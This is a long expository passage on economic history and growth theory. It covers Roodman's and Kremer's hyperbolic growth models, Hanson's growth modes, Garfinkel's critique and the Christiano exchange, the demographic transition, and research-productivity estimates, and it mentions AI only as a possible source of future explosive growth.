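David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, revived the exercise with gross world product in place of population. Output can keep funding research even when births fall. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) shows why an economy that reinvests in all its inputs accelerates. In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If a generation's reinvestment doubles all four inputs, output quadruples, because there are twice as many workers and tools and each produces twice as much. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6 and output rises from 4 units to 36, a ninefold increase.

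Robert Solow's standard model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman argues that steady growth therefore comes from that assumption, and that treating all the inputs alike leads to acceleration. This is a fair comment on the models, but whether reinvestment in technology raises output as much as his example assumes is an empirical question.

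His data begin in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 each, in 1990 dollars) and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. For the years in between, he relies mainly on Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person and on the population figures that Kremer used. Where income figures are missing before 1500, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400 in his data, although average income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death.

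Earlier researchers had drawn smooth curves through such data. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds chance. In rough terms,

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

where δ allows for depreciation or other steady change. A shock such as a plague changes the level of output, and this in turn changes all later growth. Running the model many times from 10,000 BCE gives many alternative histories. In one of the twenty that Roodman plots, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not done so by the year 5000.

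Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way. That range is for the median date and is valid only if the model has the right form. Roodman hoped that adding chance to the model would make it possible that output would never become infinite, but the probability of avoiding infinity came out at about 1 in 10^69.

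The median date moves little under some changes to the data. When Roodman multiplied the earliest figures by about 2.7 and the later ones by progressively less, it moved to 2043, and when he divided instead, it moved to 2050. But each test assumes that all the errors run in the same direction, so these tests do not show what would happen if historians had missed some ancient booms and collapses. The date is more sensitive to recent figures. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047.

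The model also greatly overestimates recent growth. The formula for the time left until infinity gives growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019 if B is 0.55 and the explosion comes 28 years later. World output grew about 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period.

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. He thinks something the model leaves out, such as natural resources or the time people need to adopt inventions, would start to matter by then. When he adds a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, output in his simulation shoots up and then collapses to zero. He takes the model's fit as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and names AI as the most plausible route to another explosion.

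### Whether the Industrial Revolution lies on the curve

Roodman's graph of the data seems to support the idea that no break took place, but its scale makes even large departures from the trend hard to see. He plots output against the years remaining until 2047, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line on which the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples. Because the vertical axis covers a 46,000-fold increase, output 50 per cent above the trend would move a point by only about 4 per cent of the graph's height.

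A stricter test is whether the model can predict later output from earlier data alone. Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and ran it forward thousands of times to 1820. Actual output in 1820, about $741 billion, was higher than in 95 per cent of the runs. He then added the 1820 figure, refitted the model and tested it on 1870, and did the same for 1913. Both times actual output was above the 90th percentile of the runs.

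If the model were right, each date would have a one in ten chance of landing that high, regardless of earlier results. The chance of three particular dates in a row doing so would be one in a thousand, and the chance of such a run anywhere among the 14 dates he tested would still be only about one in a hundred. Since 1990, by contrast, four results in a row have been unusually low. The technical paper, which also examines a single fit to all the data, traces the shortfall back to 1960.

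These results suggest that the Industrial Revolution was not an ordinary step on the curve, because the size of the world economy was not enough to account for the growth that followed. A lucky shock could explain one high reading, but the model treats shocks as independent, and growth stayed above expectations for a century even after each refit included the earlier surprises. Something lasting had changed that the model leaves out. After 1960, growth stopped rising, whereas the curve requires it to keep rising. A rise steeper than the curve predicts, followed by a levelling-off, looks more like a move from one growth rate to another than part of a continuous acceleration, and Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

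The 1820 result is the weakest of the three as evidence about industry, because world output then still depended mostly on population, and nearly everyone lived far from a cotton mill. The results for 1870 and 1913, by which time several countries had industrialised, are harder to explain without machines and coal.

Output per person fits the curve much worse than total output does. When Roodman fitted the same model to world output per person, and to French output per person as a stand-in for the most advanced economies, output in the typical simulation exploded by 6600 BCE. The actual figures stay almost flat for thousands of years and then rise within a few centuries, and the model cannot reproduce both. The smooth acceleration in total output before 1800 is therefore largely an acceleration in population. The hypothesis does worst on the rise in living standards, which is what distinguished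 the Industrial Revolution.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds a break even in the population figures. Yakovenko plots one divided by world population against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line, as in the worked example. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, taking about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then gradually sped up, and he models its rate as a constant plus a term proportional to population. On that curve, the world would have only about 0.8 billion people today, and population would become infinite in the year 3130.

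Around 1700 the population data shift from this curve to a steeper one, which soon becomes a simple hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko dates the shift to 1693 and finds that population then began growing about four times as fast as the old curve implied. He therefore rejects von Foerster's assumption that one hyperbola covers all of history. Growth also accelerated before 1700, but so slowly that it would not have produced the modern world for many centuries.

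He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and notes that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. This is hard to accept for the early years, because in 1693 Newcomen's engine was still 19 years away and England had less than 1 per cent of the world's people. Part of the fast growth after 1700 may also have been recovery, since in Kremer's table world population did not grow between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell in China.

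Yakovenko's forecast that population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion also looks doubtful, because population will pass that level well before then if it grows at anything like its recent rate. But the forecast depends on how he bends the curve after 2000, which doesn't affect the evidence for a change of pace around 1700.

Kremer's own tests also allow for a break in the relationship between population and its growth. A standard test on all his data up to 1980 found no sign of a change in 1800, but he could find one when he left out the years after 1960. He thought it plausible that people had become better at research, either because society had changed or because a group of related inventions had arrived together. So the loop between people and ideas may have been running for thousands of years, but the size of the world's population in 1760 does not explain why growth sped up as much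 as it did.

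## The alternatives: separate growth eras or a single jump

If the number of people cannot account for the speed of the Industrial Revolution, growth may not have accelerated smoothly. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into a few eras, each with its own steady rate of growth. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds good evidence of only one rise in the growth rate since farming began, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and almost no evidence that the rate had been rising beforehand. Both use largely the same ancient figures as Kremer and Roodman, and much of the debate is about whether those figures are good enough to support any theory.

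### Hanson's growth modes

The growth rate of a sum of exponential curves can rise sharply even though each curve grows at a constant rate. Suppose the old part of an economy produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while a new part produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. At first the whole economy grows by 0.08 per cent a year. After 150 years the old part produces 1,122 units and the new part 1,024, and the economy grows by more than 2 per cent a year. A historian would see a revolution, although the new part's growth rate had not changed.

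Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls an era with its own roughly constant doubling time a growth mode. He took estimates of world output from the economist Brad De Long and replaced the earliest ones with newer figures, which start with about 10,000 people two million years ago, giving him 54 data points. The estimates here come from the May 2000 version of his paper, which he revised until December 2000. A sum of four exponentials fits the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

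In that sum, output doubles every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The fourth curve doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 to 1903, but it matches no recognisable way of life. Hanson thinks the fit needs it only because plain addition makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. He therefore dropped it and combined three modes with a formula that lets each transition be fast or slow:

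output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is what the old mode contributes, y is what the new mode contributes, and a is a number that Hanson estimates for each transition. If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. If a is large, output is close to whichever of x and y is bigger, so the switch is sudden. If a is close to zero, growth passes from the old rate to the new one very slowly. Hanson prefers this version of the model. The last two columns of the table convert his figures, which he gives as numbers of doublings.

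| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed-up over the previous mode | Rise in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | more than 580-fold |

Hanson compares hunting with the growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years. In the December abstract, he writes that each mode raised world output by a factor of a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than the one before.

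The row for industry gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, but world output has never grown that fast. This is because Hanson's estimate of a for this transition is only 0.094. His formula averages the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, and with so small an a the weights take centuries to shift. On his estimates, the industrial mode had a weight of 1 per cent around 1570, 10 per cent around 1800 and 50 per cent in 2020. World output would then have been doubling about every 60 years in 1800, every 27 years in 1900 and every 14 years in 2000. So Hanson's model also shows continuous acceleration from 1500 to 2000, and it differs from a hyperbola mainly before and after that period.

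The farming transition was much sharper, with a at 2.4. Farming's weight rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years, fewer than three of its doubling times, while industry's takes about 430 years, nearly 70 of its doubling times. Hanson reads a value of a above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, and a value below 1 as a sign that the two helped each other. Farming replaced hunting because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and workers. Industry complemented farming, because better farming freed workers for factories and farmers took up industrial technology.

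Hanson doubts that "farming" and "industry" are quite the right names, though. If the new mode overtakes the old one only in 2020, much of the modern non-farm economy must still belong to the old mode. He looked for activities that were already growing at the new pace when the rest of the economy was not. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He tentatively suggests that the new mode may be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

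Size matters in his account too. He suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why one did not start earlier. Growth would hardly respond to size until the economy crossed that threshold, whereas in Kremer's theory each additional person speeds growth up a little.

To test his models, Hanson refitted them using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, because it put the arrival of industry in 2060. The test is good evidence that the sum can extrapolate a mode already under way, but not that either model could have predicted the arrival of industry, since the data already included more than a century of it.

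The preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since. In a later popular article, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson repeated that the world was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. On his estimates, world output should have grown by about 5 per cent in 2000 and faster every year after, but it grew by about 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019. Roodman's more basic objection is that the model, taken literally, implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and needed only time to become visible.

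### Where the ancient figures come from

Most long-run estimates of world population are based on a few older ones. Newberry (2023) compared the main datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and found that nearly all are educated guesses, most of them adjusted from earlier guesses. Kremer, Maddison and HYDE, a widely used Dutch database, all draw on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who based their estimates for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

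De Long's output figures add little independent information. He measured how income per person was related to population in recent centuries, for which Maddison had estimates of both, and used that relationship to calculate earlier incomes from Kremer's population figures. Hanson's series before the nineteenth century is therefore largely derived from population. The team behind HYDE cautiously puts the margin of error in its population estimates at 5 per cent for 1900, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 95 per cent for 10,000 BC. Its less cautious margins are twice as wide.

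Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for the whole period from 10,000 to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. To see what these figures would show if they were accurate, he fitted the general growth equation to population, starting in 10,000 BC and adding one data point at a time. The equation's exponent, b, is 0 for exponential growth and 1 in Kremer's simplest model. The estimate of b is not significantly above 0 until the data reach about 1750. For the data up to 1700, its margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 0.5.

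That range excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it includes both steady growth and a moderate acceleration, so the result does not show that growth was steady. The result also depends on how the growth rates are weighted. If each rate is weighted by the number of years it covers, b is significantly above 0 for most of the period. But nearly all of that effect comes from one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC, when farming began. Without this point, b is again not significantly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

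Garfinkel also explains why Kremer's equation fits all of history so well. If population had not grown at all before 1700 and had grown by 2 per cent a year from then on, growth would be zero when population was small and high when it was large. The regression would then find b well above zero, even though growth had changed only once. A fit to the whole series, including the Industrial Revolution, therefore cannot distinguish a long acceleration from a single lasting rise in growth. That requires testing the earlier centuries alone, where the data are worst.

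### Evidence that does not come from guesses

Archaeologists estimate population differently, by counting the radiocarbon-dated objects from each period, such as bones and charcoal, and assuming that more people leave more remains. Garfinkel worked from published graphs of these data rather than analysing them statistically. Most of the graphs show a large burst of growth within a few thousand years, often when intensive farming reached the region, followed by a level or falling population. During the bursts, population grew about as fast as it is thought to have grown between the years 1 and 1500. If so, population had already grown at medieval rates before the Middle Ages.

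*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, by Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, poses a bigger problem for all of these theories. It estimates that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04 per cent a year for most of the past 12,000 years, doubling about every 1,700 years. Societies taking up farming grew no faster than those that kept foraging. This fits neither a steady acceleration nor Hanson's farming mode, in which output grew about twice as fast as this estimate and far faster than under hunting.

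The radiocarbon record may be an unreliable guide to past population. Remains decay, and people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so a jump in the number of dated objects need not mean a jump in the number of people. Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that these data are useless for choosing between the theories. He had also looked at genetic estimates, but a commenter objected that they measure effective population size, which can fall while the number of living people rises, for example when one tribe wipes out another. Garfinkel thought the commenter was probably right. The same problem may affect Hanson's starting figure of 10,000 people, which also comes from genetics.

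China probably has the best long-run population records. Garfinkel sees surges and contractions in these too, with no clear upward trend in the growth rate. McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, which is faster than Europe's population grew between 1500 and 1700.

Garfinkel concludes that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution is at least as consistent with the evidence as a long acceleration, and that historians know very little about growth before then. He leans towards the one-off change for other reasons. Most prominent economic historians favour some version of it. The key inventions came overwhelmingly from Britain, while China, with something like 30 times as many people, made almost no technical progress. South Korea has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, so something other than population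 size can hold growth down, and growth can surge when that obstacle is removed. Newberry's review partly supports this view. He sees two turning points in world population, at the start of farming and around 1750, but only one in income per person.

### The exchange with Christiano and Roodman

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote the longest reply to Garfinkel's post. He provisionally accepted the main point about the data. Historians could easily be wrong about the population in the year 1 by a factor of 1.5, and correcting an error of that size could remove the apparent speed-up after that date. But he did not think this helped the case for a one-off change much. He argued that data this poor can't count against a trend either, so people are left with whatever they found more plausible beforehand.

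One of Christiano's calculations shows how much depends on the estimate of the population in the year 0. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had been growing at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied 13,000-fold before the year 0. Kremer's figures imply about 40-fold, and nobody thinks they are wrong by that much, so growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. But if the population in the year 0 was larger than historians believe, so that it only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold. The figure for 10,000 BC is uncertain enough that this could easily be consistent with Kremer's 40-fold.

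They then argued about which theory was more plausible to begin with. Hanson's preferred model has eight adjustable numbers, a level and a growth rate for each of three modes and two values of a, whereas a simple hyperbola has three. Extra numbers make any model fit better, whether or not it is true, but they also spread its probability over more possibilities. Even someone who thinks modes and acceleration equally likely has to divide their belief in modes among many combinations of dates and rates, so each combination starts out less probable. Christiano added that people take the jumps seriously mainly because of a general sense that the farming and industrial revolutions were distinct events, and that this sense rests on the kind of guesswork Garfinkel distrusts.

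Garfinkel agreed that historians' accounts rest on weak evidence and often contradict each other. He still found a change of regime plausible because foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow in such different ways. For instance, foragers who keep moving cannot accumulate much capital, and farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants. He named seven such differences between farming and industrial economies. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change harder to explain, because something has to make them all change together. Garfinkel thought that each had probably helped to set off the next, but admitted that no existing account of this is quite satisfying. Christiano's argument about lists of causes is the stronger one, but a sudden change can have a single cause. In Hansen and Prescott's model, it happens when factories become profitable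 at the going wage.

Christiano's other objection was that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, and Garfinkel considers only the data from those centuries at all reliable. Hanson's results support Christiano. A plain sum of three exponentials fitted visibly much worse than four, and Hanson could drop the fourth only by making the industrial transition extremely slow. Garfinkel answered that he was not committed to exponentials. A change that spread from country to country over centuries need not look like a sum of neat curves, and the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas gave Europe and China a one-time boost. The alternative he finds most likely is that growth in each earlier era was irregular but stayed below some rough ceiling. This may well be true, but it is hard to refute because almost any pattern before 1700 would be consistent with it.

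China came up again as a possible counterexample to the idea of a one-off change. Christiano noted that its population seemed to have more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, which looked like acceleration outside Europe. Garfinkel replied that farmers had used American crops to cultivate land too poor for rice or wheat, that living standards probably fell, and that there is little sign of new invention. Christiano accepted that the fast growth was probably temporary and that it was reasonable to say China was nowhere close to an industrial revolution. But he did not think one was unlikely in the long run. He thought there was a good chance that China would have been inventing and growing rapidly again within 500 years, and a delay of a few centuries is not surprising on that timescale.

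Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano, but his criticisms of Garfinkel were about method. Garfinkel had mainly tested whether b is 1, yet any b above 0 gives a curve that reaches infinity, and Roodman's estimate for world output is 0.55. Garfinkel fully accepted this and added that his document was confusing, and potentially misleading in places, because it mixed tests of whether b is 1 with tests of whether b is above 0.

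Garfinkel also accepted Roodman's complaint that he had never specified what would confirm or refute the theory. Roodman argued that any curve can fit any data if the errors can take any values. A proper model has to state how the errors behave, usually that each is independent of the last, so that researchers can check whether they do. Garfinkel's imaginary population, which grows at a constant 2 per cent after 1700, illustrates the problem. A hyperbola fitted to it would keep predicting faster growth, so its errors would eventually all fall on the same side. Kremer had checked his errors for such patterns, so Roodman thought Garfinkel had been too quick to dismiss Kremer's regressions.

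Garfinkel then proposed a test: given accurate population figures from 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic allowance for chance, the estimate of b should not be significantly below 0.5. Christiano preferred to pick a moment in history, look a few doublings ahead and see whether growth had sped up. A test that counts years gives most of the weight to prehistory, while one that counts doublings gives more to recent times. In Roodman's data, world output doubled between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019. In Kremer's, population doubled only about five times in the ten thousand years before the year 1. Garfinkel's test is better suited to finding out why the Industrial Revolution happened, but it needs data that nobody has. Christiano's is closer to what a forecaster wants to know.

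By the end they were closer than their opening positions suggest. Roodman wrote that accelerations may be best seen as episodes, since the growth up to 1820 was unexpected under his own model, and he put significant weight on all the episodes being in the past. Garfinkel claimed only that a one-off change was about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola. Christiano's view of the future barely changed, because he had only ever concluded from economic history that growth may or may not speed up again.

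### What each reading implies

If growth has been accelerating for ten thousand years, the steady growth of recent decades is a departure from the trend, and the simplest forecast is that acceleration will eventually resume. Christiano still considers this the most likely outcome, though he doesn't claim that any particular version of it is likely. Garfinkel is more sceptical. He argues that when the growth rate of something has recently jumped, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits, but extending it usually gives bad predictions because most such jumps are one-off changes.

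Hanson thinks the present mode will continue until a faster one overtakes it, which could happen within a century and bring doubling times of weeks or less. Roodman points out that a series of modes, each much shorter than the last, also reaches infinity at a finite date. The blogger and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky had used Roodman's projection to argue that this century could be the most important in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he says most of that argument would survive if the past turned out to consist of separate modes, because either reading undermines the assumption that growth will stay as it is. But he admits that his case would be somewhat weaker, and that there is no strong reason to expect modes to arrive on any schedule.

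Garfinkel wrote that someone fully convinced that growth had jumped twice, with farming and with industry, should put the chance of another jump above 50 per cent. If growth jumped only once, history doesn't show how often such jumps happen, so there is much less reason to expect another. Growth could even fall again. A commenter on Garfinkel's post suggested that the number of transformative inventions may be finite, and that people made most of them in the past 200 years. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, added that each invention raises output by a limited amount. The tractor, for example, stopped adding to growth once every farm had one, so growth continues only while people keep inventing things.

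AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) leaves the question open, although its rough plot of output against doubling time puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend. If the revolution was a single sharp break with the past, its most likely cause was the new technology of the time, which would mean that a few inventions can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy. Forecasters would then learn little from extending a curve, and would need to ask whether some new technology could have an effect as large as that of coal and steam.

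## Why growth stopped accelerating

Growth stopped accelerating in the richest countries around the end of the nineteenth century, whether the growth rate had risen smoothly until then or in a single jump. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, doubling about every 35 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). The Great Depression is the only real interruption. The record is less regular in England and Western Europe (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*).

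World growth kept rising for longer. Angus Maddison estimated that it averaged about 4.9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973, when Western Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States, and about 3 per cent from then until the end of the century. It was 3.7 per cent between 2000 and 2019.

According to Davidson, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the next had been shorter in the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and the world economy would have been growing by 30 per cent a year before 1950.

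### Fewer children and more schooling

Davidson attributes the end of acceleration to the demographic transition, the change from many births and many early deaths to few of both. Deaths usually fell first, so population grew quickly for some decades until births fell too. Women in England and Wales had nearly five children on average in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s. Davidson says the transition broke the loop between people and ideas around 1880.

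Births fell partly because children became more expensive. A child who starts farm work at eight soon earns part of his keep, while one who stays at school earns nothing until later. As wages rose, parents also gave up more income for each hour they spent on childcare.

Oded Galor and David Weil built this choice into a model of the whole of economic history in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000). Parents in the model care about their own consumption, the number of their children and how much those children will be able to earn. Once they have enough to live on, they spend a fixed share of their time on their children:

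children per parent × (basic time per child + schooling time per child) = share of time spent on children

Suppose each parent spends 30 per cent of their time on children, and raising a child without schooling takes 10 per cent of one parent's time. A couple then has six children. If schooling takes another 10 per cent per child, the couple has three, and if it takes another 20 per cent, they have two, so the population stops growing.

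Poor parents have to work most of the time to feed themselves, so any rise in income frees time for more children, as in Malthus. Technology improves faster if the population is larger or better schooled, and faster improvement makes schooling more valuable because schooled workers cope better with new methods. For thousands of years, only population growth speeds up technology. Eventually technology changes fast enough for parents to invest in their children's schooling, which speeds up technology further. Births rise at first, because families have more to spend, and then fall as schooling takes up more of the parents' time.

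This roughly matches England, where population growth rose after 1760 and births began to fall in the 1870s. It fits France less well, because births there started falling in the late eighteenth century, before most of the country had industry or schools. A Princeton University project on European fertility also found that births began to fall at about the same time in provinces with very different levels of development, and that provinces sharing a language tended to change together. Custom and knowledge of birth control probably mattered as well as wages and schools.

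In Galor and Weil's model, economic growth can continue forever with a constant population because schooling and technology sustain each other. If the population kept growing, economic growth would keep speeding up. In Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), births also rise and then fall as people get richer, but ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Growth after the transition depends on how fast the number of researchers is rising, and it fades if that number levels off.

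Evidence from the twentieth century supports Jones on this point, because the number of researchers rose enormously and growth did not. His simulations also suggest that the loop between people and ideas only partly explains the move to modern growth. He concluded that arguably the most important factor was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors.

### Growth that needs ever more researchers

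Economists call theories like Jones's semi-endogenous. People inside the model produce the technology, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth. Jones's equation for ideas has the same form as the one behind the acceleration condition, with researchers in place of the whole population. More researchers raise the growth rate of technology, A, by an amount that depends on λ, and better technology lowers it by an amount that depends on β, so it stays constant only if the two effects cancel. If the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year, they cancel when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times n:

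long-run growth rate of A = λn/β

Jones multiplies this by another number, 1 in the example below, that measures how strongly technology raises output per person. Researchers cannot outnumber the population, so in the long run n is population growth.

With λ = 1 and β = 3, if the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, technology's long-run growth rate is a third of a per cent a year, which doubles technology in about 210 years. If technology currently improves by 1 per cent a year, growth gradually falls towards that rate because research at first becomes about 3 per cent harder each year, while the number of researchers grows by only 1 per cent. The table shows the same example with a constant and a shrinking number of researchers.

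| Number of researchers | Growth of technology after 100 years, % a year | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 0.44 | 1.83 | Growth settles at 0.33% a year |
| Stays constant | 0.25 | 1.59 | Growth fades towards zero |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.13 | 1.43 | Technology never passes 1.59 |

Jones studied the last case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

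American growth stayed at 2 per cent a year after births fell, and Jones attributes most of it to changes that can happen only once. Of the 2 percentage points a year since 1950, he attributes 0.5 to more schooling, 0.2 to a rise in the share of people in work (largely women), 0.3 to better use of talent as discrimination declined, and 0.7 to a rise in the share of people doing research. Only about 0.3 comes from population growth. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century and has since levelled off for new generations.

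Such changes can raise growth for decades without raising the long-run rate. In the example where the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, doubling the share of people in research would double growth at first. But the extra ideas would make later ones harder to find, and growth would fall back to a third of a per cent a year. Technology would end up 26 per cent higher than without the change (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

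The split between research and population in these accounts is rough. Jones assumes a value of 1/3 for λ/β and labour force growth of 1 per cent a year, and attributes the remaining growth to research. The theory also doesn't explain why several unrelated one-off changes added up to nearly the same total for well over a century. Still, the accounts explain how economic growth could stop accelerating when births fell, yet not slow down straight away. Parents who had fewer children sent them to school for longer, and more of those children became researchers.

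### How fast ideas become harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard estimates of β. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If β were zero and λ were 1, research productivity would stay constant however advanced the technology became.

Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, or 35 per cent growth a year. Some forty years later, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers, an increase of about 7 per cent a year. Since growth stayed constant, β is 7 divided by 35, or 0.2.

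The number of researchers in the American economy has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen. From this evidence, Jones estimates that β is about 3 if λ is 1. The estimates for corn and soybeans are around 6 or 7. With a β of 0.2, the estimate for chips, doubling a technology makes the next one per cent improvement about 15 per cent harder, while a β of 3 makes it eight times as hard. Research productivity has fallen dramatically for chips, but unusually slowly for the amount of progress made.

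Jason Crawford thinks research productivity is a misleading measure because it compares a percentage rate with a head count. In *Exponential growth is the baseline*, on his blog The Roots of Progress, he repeats Scott Alexander's calculation that American growth would now be 50 per cent a year if it had risen in line with the number of researchers since 1930. He argues that nobody should have expected this and that steady growth from ever more researchers is normal. This is a good reason not to read the figures as a sign of decline. But it does not affect the use of β here, because acceleration depends on whether a growing number of people can produce percentage improvements faster and faster.

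Newer work questions the explanation more than the numbers. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, follows patenting by all American firms over 46 years. It finds that patents per researcher rose and that the link between patents and growth was fairly stable. *The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds that research by American manufacturers now raises output more than it used to, but that rivals' research has also become more effective and makes each innovation obsolete sooner. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

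If these researchers are right, firms are still good at finding ideas, but the economy gets less growth from them. The loop between people and ideas depends on that growth, so a β of 3 can still describe the modern economy as a whole. But that value would partly reflect how modern firms compete, which makes it a worse guide to the eighteenth century.

New fields may also offset the difficulty of making progress in old ones. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics and found that topics tend to grow, peak and fade while the total number of articles rises. But the number of articles doesn't measure their value.

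### Whether the old loop could accelerate

While births still followed output, growth accelerated only if λ/α was greater than β, where α is the land share. Dividing both sides by λ gives 1/α > β/λ, which is easier to test because the data determine the ratio β/λ more precisely than either λ or β alone. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, the same history would give a β of 1.5 instead of 3, so β/λ would still be 3.

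The value of β depends on how technology is defined. In the Malthusian equations, A multiplies the whole of output, so a 1 per cent rise in A raises output by 1 per cent. In Jones's growth accounts, technology multiplies only labour. If labour earns about two-thirds of income, a 1 per cent rise in his measure raises output by only two-thirds of a per cent. It then takes a 1.5 per cent rise in his measure to match a 1 per cent rise in A, so a β of 3 in his units becomes 4.5 in the Malthusian equations. This conversion applies to Jones's accounts, where λ/β is 1/3, but not to an estimate of 3 based on ordinary productivity figures, so the table shows both values of β. Growth accelerates if λ − αβ, shown in the last two columns, is positive.

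| Land share (α) | Highest β that allows acceleration | λ − αβ if β is 3 | λ − αβ if β is 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (England before 1760, Bouscasse and colleagues) | 1.85 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.33 (Kremer's generous figure) | 3.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.29 (England in 1860, Bouscasse and colleagues) | 3.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

With modern values of β, then, the loop would not have been explosive for most of history. Growth accelerates only in the bottom row, and only slightly. In the top row, where λ − αβ is −0.6, the growth rate of technology should have fallen by more than 90% between 10,000 BCE and 1600, because world population grew more than a hundredfold. In Kremer's figures, population instead grew about twice as fast from the year 1 to 1600 as in the previous ten thousand years. Those figures are poor, but their errors are unlikely to be large enough to hide such a fall.

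Either ideas were easier to find in the past or something besides the number of people was speeding up invention, and both are plausible. Estimates of β range from 0.2 to 7 across modern products, so there is little reason to expect a single value from the first farms to the present. Corn and soybeans have some of the highest values, which is some evidence against ideas having been easier to find, since most pre-industrial progress was in farming. But people had already been improving those crops for thousands of years when researchers started measuring.

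The modern estimate of β may also be too high. Jones suspects that official figures undercount research, for example by leaving out most of the effort that goes into starting a new firm. If informal tinkering made up a larger share of research in the 1930s than it does now, research effort has grown more slowly than the official figures suggest. If it had grown half as fast, β would be roughly half as large, close to the 1.85 in the top row. The estimate is good enough to show that a larger population did not automatically mean faster growth, but not to prove that the loop before 1880 was too weak to accelerate growth.

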